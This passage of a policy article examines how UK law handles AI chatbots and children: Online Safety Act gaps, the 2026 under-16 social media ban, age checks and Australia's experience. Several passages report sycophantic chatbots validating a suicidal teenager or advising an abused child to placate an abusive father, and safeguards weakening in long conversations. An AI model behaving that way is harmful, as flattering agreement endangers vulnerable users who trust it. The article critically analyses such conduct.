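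If children are likely to use a service, the company must protect them from some legal material as well as illegal material. The most serious category of legal material includes pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Since 25 July 2025, user-to-user services that allow such content have had to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. A company can compare a user's face with a photo ID, estimate age from a selfie or check for a credit card, but it can't simply ask for a date of birth.

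Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to block the service in Britain. But it can act only on harms the Online Safety Act covers, and, as Ofcom explains to parents, the Act has never set a minimum age for social media.

### Why a private conversation can fall outside the Act

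Ofcom says a chatbot is not subject to regulation if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

If a 15-year-old told such a chatbot that she wanted to die, and it replied that her family would understand, the Act would not cover the reply. The chatbot is not a user-to-user service, because no other user can see the exchange. It is not a search service either, because it wrote the reply without searching the web, and the reply is not pornography, which the Act also covers. If somebody posted the same words under her Instagram photo, the Act would apply, even if a machine had written them.

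Parliament designed the Act mainly for companies that host what other people post. A chatbot company's own product generates the harmful words, which ought to make the company more responsible for them, but it can have fewer duties under the Act than Instagram does.

The scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social platform X, shows how much depends on where a chatbot's output appears. In late 2025 users began prompting Grok to "undress" photographs of real people, including children, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026). Computer Weekly reported an analysis by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok over eight days. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January.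 Three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, but Ofcom kept the investigation open.

Ofcom could act quickly because Grok's images were appearing on X, a user-to-user service, where the Online Safety Act treats AI-generated posts like any others. When a chatbot encourages a teenager's despair in private, other users can't see the messages to report them.

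The gap is narrower than it first appears, however. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in its July 2026 response to a public consultation, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), that the Act already covered most of the chatbots that children use most, for example because many can search the web. The department said these services must already act on illegal content and material harmful to children, such as instructions for eating disorders. It is less clear how well rules about search results fit a sympathetic reply that a chatbot generates without searching.

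### What changed in 2026

Keir Starmer's government began consulting on a social media ban for under-16s in January. That month the House of Lords voted for a ban, and more than 60 Labour MPs backed one. In February the government said it would also close the chatbot loophole, according to Reuters' *UK considers fast ban on social media for teens* (2026). The full consultation opened in March and covered minimum ages, restricted features and time limits for chatbots, according to Wilson Sonsini's *UK Announces Social Media Ban and Broader Online Restrictions* (2026).

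Parliament gave ministers the necessary powers before the consultation closed. The Crime and Policing Act and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act became law at the end of April, and in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to use both to amend the Online Safety Act. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers order specified internet services to keep out children below a given age or to restrict particular features for them, according to Reed Smith's *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety*. Ministers can do this by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament.

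On 15 June the government announced it would ban social media companies from serving under-16s. It said nine in ten parents had backed this in the consultation, which drew more than 116,000 responses. Those parents chose to respond, so the figure doesn't show what parents in general think.

The June announcement also included an age limit of 18 for some companion apps. According to CMS (2026), the limit would cover chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play, while other chatbots would have to restrict "intimate functionalities" for children. A 12-year-old could apparently still use an app that offers a devoted but platonic friend.

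In July the government added that chatbots would have to impose regular breaks on under-18s. It left the length and frequency of the breaks to be settled with experts. It also promised action on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, and said it might ban children from some of them if other safeguards failed.

Andy Burnham's government laid the first regulations before Parliament on 8 December. According to *Childhood first* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), platforms will have to use highly effective age checks to keep out under-16s from 26 May 2027. The government expects the ban to cover YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X, Reddit and Discord, among others. A month earlier, Coldicutt (2026) had reported in *Why can't the UK make good online safety policy?* that the ban would extend to popular services with private messaging, but the government said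 in December that children would keep their messaging apps.

| Measure | Who it covers | Stage reached by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social media accounts | Under-16s | Regulations before Parliament, to apply from 26 May 2027 |
| Age limit for sexual or romantic chatbots | Under-18s | Announced in June |
| Regular breaks from chatbots | Under-18s | Announced in July |
| Duty on all chatbots to act on illegal content | All users | Powers taken, with a promise to use them |
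| Bans on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice | Children | Under consideration |

The ban will do little about chatbots. It applies to platforms where users can view other users' content and that also have an infinite feed or other features designed to keep people engaged. A private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't include other users' posts, so the 2026 regulations repeat the distinction that created the gap in the 2023 Act. In July DSIT promised further regulations within a year, which means the chatbot rules could arrive as late as summer 2027.

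Even then, the promise to close the loophole concerns illegal content. Encouraging suicide can be a crime, but telling a miserable boy that he is right to trust nobody else is not. PoliticsHome published an account from a child whom a chatbot had advised to stay calm and not provoke an abusive father. That is terrible advice, but probably legal. The article argues that "we cannot regulate AI only at the point where it becomes criminal", and sycophancy is a good example of why, since it does harm through legal replies.

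### Privacy and free expression

An age limit affects adults too, because a company can't identify children without checking everyone's age. EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that the Online Safety Act already forces people of all ages to prove their age to open millions of websites. Some adults will hand over a passport scan or a selfie, and others will decide not to read the page.

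The government replies that most people will barely notice the age checks. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many adults will need no new check, for instance because their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card attached.

This reply works better for Facebook than for chatbots. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so no account is old enough to prove its user's age. People also tell chatbots things they wouldn't post, and a user who has just shown a passport may be less willing to ask about an abortion or a drinking problem. A company can reduce that risk by having a separate firm check ages and pass on only a yes or no, but users then have to trust both firms.

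Age checks are also harder at 16 than at 18. Few 15- or 16-year-olds have a credit card or a driving licence, and software that estimates age from a face can't reliably tell someone a month under 16 from someone a month over. Strict settings shut out many 17-year-olds, but loosening them lets in many 14-year-olds. The government asked Ofcom to assess which methods would work at this age, and SCL's *Social media to be banned for under-16s* reported that the assessment was due by the end of October.

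*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, recommends a child flag instead. A parent marks a child's device or account, and services that detect the mark apply their protections for children. Adults do not have to prove their age. The idea is attractive for families who are already worried, but the parents of Mathias Habib, the Lebanese boy whose father is suing OpenAI, were not worried and might never have set the flag.

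### Evasion, and what happened in Australia

Many children already get past age checks. DSIT cites research by Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted doing so. Most methods were simple, such as entering a false date of birth (13% of 9- to 16-year-olds) or borrowing someone else's account (9%). The government decided against age limits for VPNs, which hide a user's location, partly because children also use them to protect their privacy.

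Australia's under-16 ban, which took effect in December 2025, is the first national test. By mid-January, according to the Australian government, platforms had cut off about 4.7 million accounts. The number of children kept off the platforms may be lower, because a child may have had accounts on several of them and could quickly open new ones.

Finlay (2026), Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, opposes a blanket ban and cites early evidence in *The UK's social media ban* that many children still had access. *We are giving Big Tech what they want*, which also opposes such bans, argues that a ban stays effective only if changing social norms and further regulation reinforce it.

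The number of closed accounts doesn't show how much less time Australian children spend on social media, or whether they are happier. Britain may get better evidence, since the Wellcome Trust is funding independent studies of tens of thousands of teenagers to measure the ban's effect on mental health.

Supporters reply that a ban that some children evade can still be worth having. Dunn (2026) argues in *The social media ban won't work. It's still a good thing* that the ban will have been worthwhile even if only some under-16s break the habit. *When the Algorithm Finds You First*, from RUSI, a defence think tank concerned about violent extremism, similarly says that a first layer of protection is better than none.

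Much of the benefit of a social media ban depends on many children leaving together. A girl loses little by leaving Snapchat if all her friends have left, but she misses out if most of them stay. She doesn't need her friends to be there when she uses a chatbot, so an age limit could help her even if everyone else ignored it. By the same reasoning, a lonely boy who gets round the limit still has the same chatbot as before, even if other children obey it.

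Children who obey the social media ban could turn to general-purpose chatbots, which will still be available. It would be a poor outcome if they swapped arguments with strangers on TikTok for a chatbot that never disagrees with them. According to Slaughter and May's *UK to ban social media for under-16s*, Ofcom has recognised the risk of children moving to other services and will publish a report on it in the ban's first year.

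### Teenagers with nowhere else to go

Some teenagers find company online that they can't find at school. Cunliffe (2026), in *We need better social media*, describes herself as a "nerdy misfit adolescent" who found sanctuary on *Lord of the Rings* forums and learned to write by arguing there under pseudonyms. She thinks she wouldn't have her career if there had been a ban. One successful journalist's experience can't show how often this happens, and early web hobby forums were gentler than modern feeds. But gay teenagers in hostile homes, or disabled teenagers who rarely go out, may have no equivalent offline.

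The government points out that children will keep access to messaging apps, games and educational sites. Those help a child stay in touch with people she already knows, but an isolated child may not know anyone like her.

The government also tested restrictions in a small trial. For four weeks, around 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17 each had either no social media apps, a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app, an overnight curfew or no restriction. Teenagers under the restrictions generally reported better sleep and concentration, though some felt isolated from their friends and some tried to get round the rules. The curfew disrupted their social lives least. The results come from interviews with families, who knew which restriction they were testing and so may have reported the improvements they expected.

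With chatbots, the concern about isolated teenagers overlaps with Hinsliff's earlier complaint about waiting lists. If ministers ban children from using chatbots that give poor mental health advice, some of the children who lose access will be waiting months to see a therapist. A bad chatbot may be worse than no help at all, though that may not be true of a mediocre one that reliably tells children to ring Childline.

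### Do bans let companies off?

Index on Censorship's *Governments should be protecting free expression not banning social media for under-16s* (2026) argues that a ban could let technology companies avoid responsibility for moderating content. Full Fact's *Banning social media for under-16s could create more problems than it solves* (2026) also opposes a ban, though the fact-checking charity wants a "major reset" in society's relationship with the big companies. Molly Russell's father had made a similar objection.

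The worry is that once the law bans children from a platform, the company has less reason to spend money making it safe for them. It can treat any child it finds there as someone who shouldn't have been there. Children who got in anyway, who may include some of the most determined and unhappy, would then be using a product nobody designed with them in mind.

*Of course we should ban kids from social media* (Holdroyd, 2026) compares a social media ban to the ban on selling alcohol to under-18s, which Nancy Astor persuaded Parliament to pass in 1923. Holdroyd thinks opponents of a social media ban misunderstand how health policy works, since the drinking age has been kept even though some teenagers get hold of cider. The analogy answers complaints about evasion well, but it is weaker when applied to chatbots, because an AI company can change how its chatbot behaves, whereas a distiller can't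 make whisky that is safe for a 12-year-old.

A restriction can also encourage companies to redesign their products. The government plans to stop children from livestreaming or talking to strangers on any service unless the company can show that it manages those features safely for them. If ministers took the same approach to chatbots that simulate friendship, a company that wanted young customers would first have to prove its product safe. Hinsliff discussed a similar idea for smartglasses, which would need official approval before sale.

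The Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics, recommends restricting design features that make AI systems seem human or maximise engagement for under-16s, whether or not a system offers romance. This would cover platonic companions, which the government's age limit misses. Australia has put duties on the companies alongside its ban. According to Digital Watch's *Australia introduces strict online child safety rules covering AI chatbots*, the country's new codes require companion apps and other chatbots to keep sexually explicit and self-harm material from children.

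### A 16-year-old and a 23-year-old

Adam Raine, at 16, and Zane Shamblin, at 23, are a useful test of what the British proposals would do, though both were Americans.

An under-16 limit, even one that covered chatbots, would not have kept Adam or Shamblin away from ChatGPT at the time of their deaths. Neither would the planned age limit for sexual and romantic chatbots, since ChatGPT is a general-purpose product. A limit of 18 for every chatbot would have excluded Adam, if he had not got round it, but no plausible age limit would have affected Shamblin. A limit of 18 would also have excluded sixth-formers who wanted help with chemistry, which is roughly how Adam's own use began.

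Compulsory breaks would have applied to Adam but not to Shamblin. They might have given Adam a reason to go downstairs, but if he had returned to the same long conversation ten minutes later, the chatbot's safeguards would probably have been no stronger.

A duty on the company could have covered both of them. For example, the law could require OpenAI to test before releasing a model whether its safeguards still work in long conversations, and to bring in a person when a user seems to be in danger. This might not have saved either life, and the details would be difficult to work out.

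Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a given week and 1,000 of them are in immediate danger. The company's detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who are not, so only about one alert in twelve will be correct. That is acceptable if an alert makes the chatbot stop agreeing with the user and offer a call with a counsellor, but intolerable if every alert sent a police car.

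Duties are also harder to enforce than age limits. Ofcom can check fairly easily whether a company asks for proof of age, but it is much harder to decide whether a chatbot is too agreeable, particularly when the company replaces the model every few months. A vague duty could leave companies to define safety for themselves. Ofcom would need its own tests, such as long simulated conversations with a user whose mood steadily worsens.

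AI firms would still need to check ages if the law put duties on them. If the law required OpenAI to alert the parents of a suicidal 16-year-old, the company would have to know that he was 16. A suicidal 23-year-old would reasonably expect the company not to contact his parents without his consent, so it would need another way to get him help.
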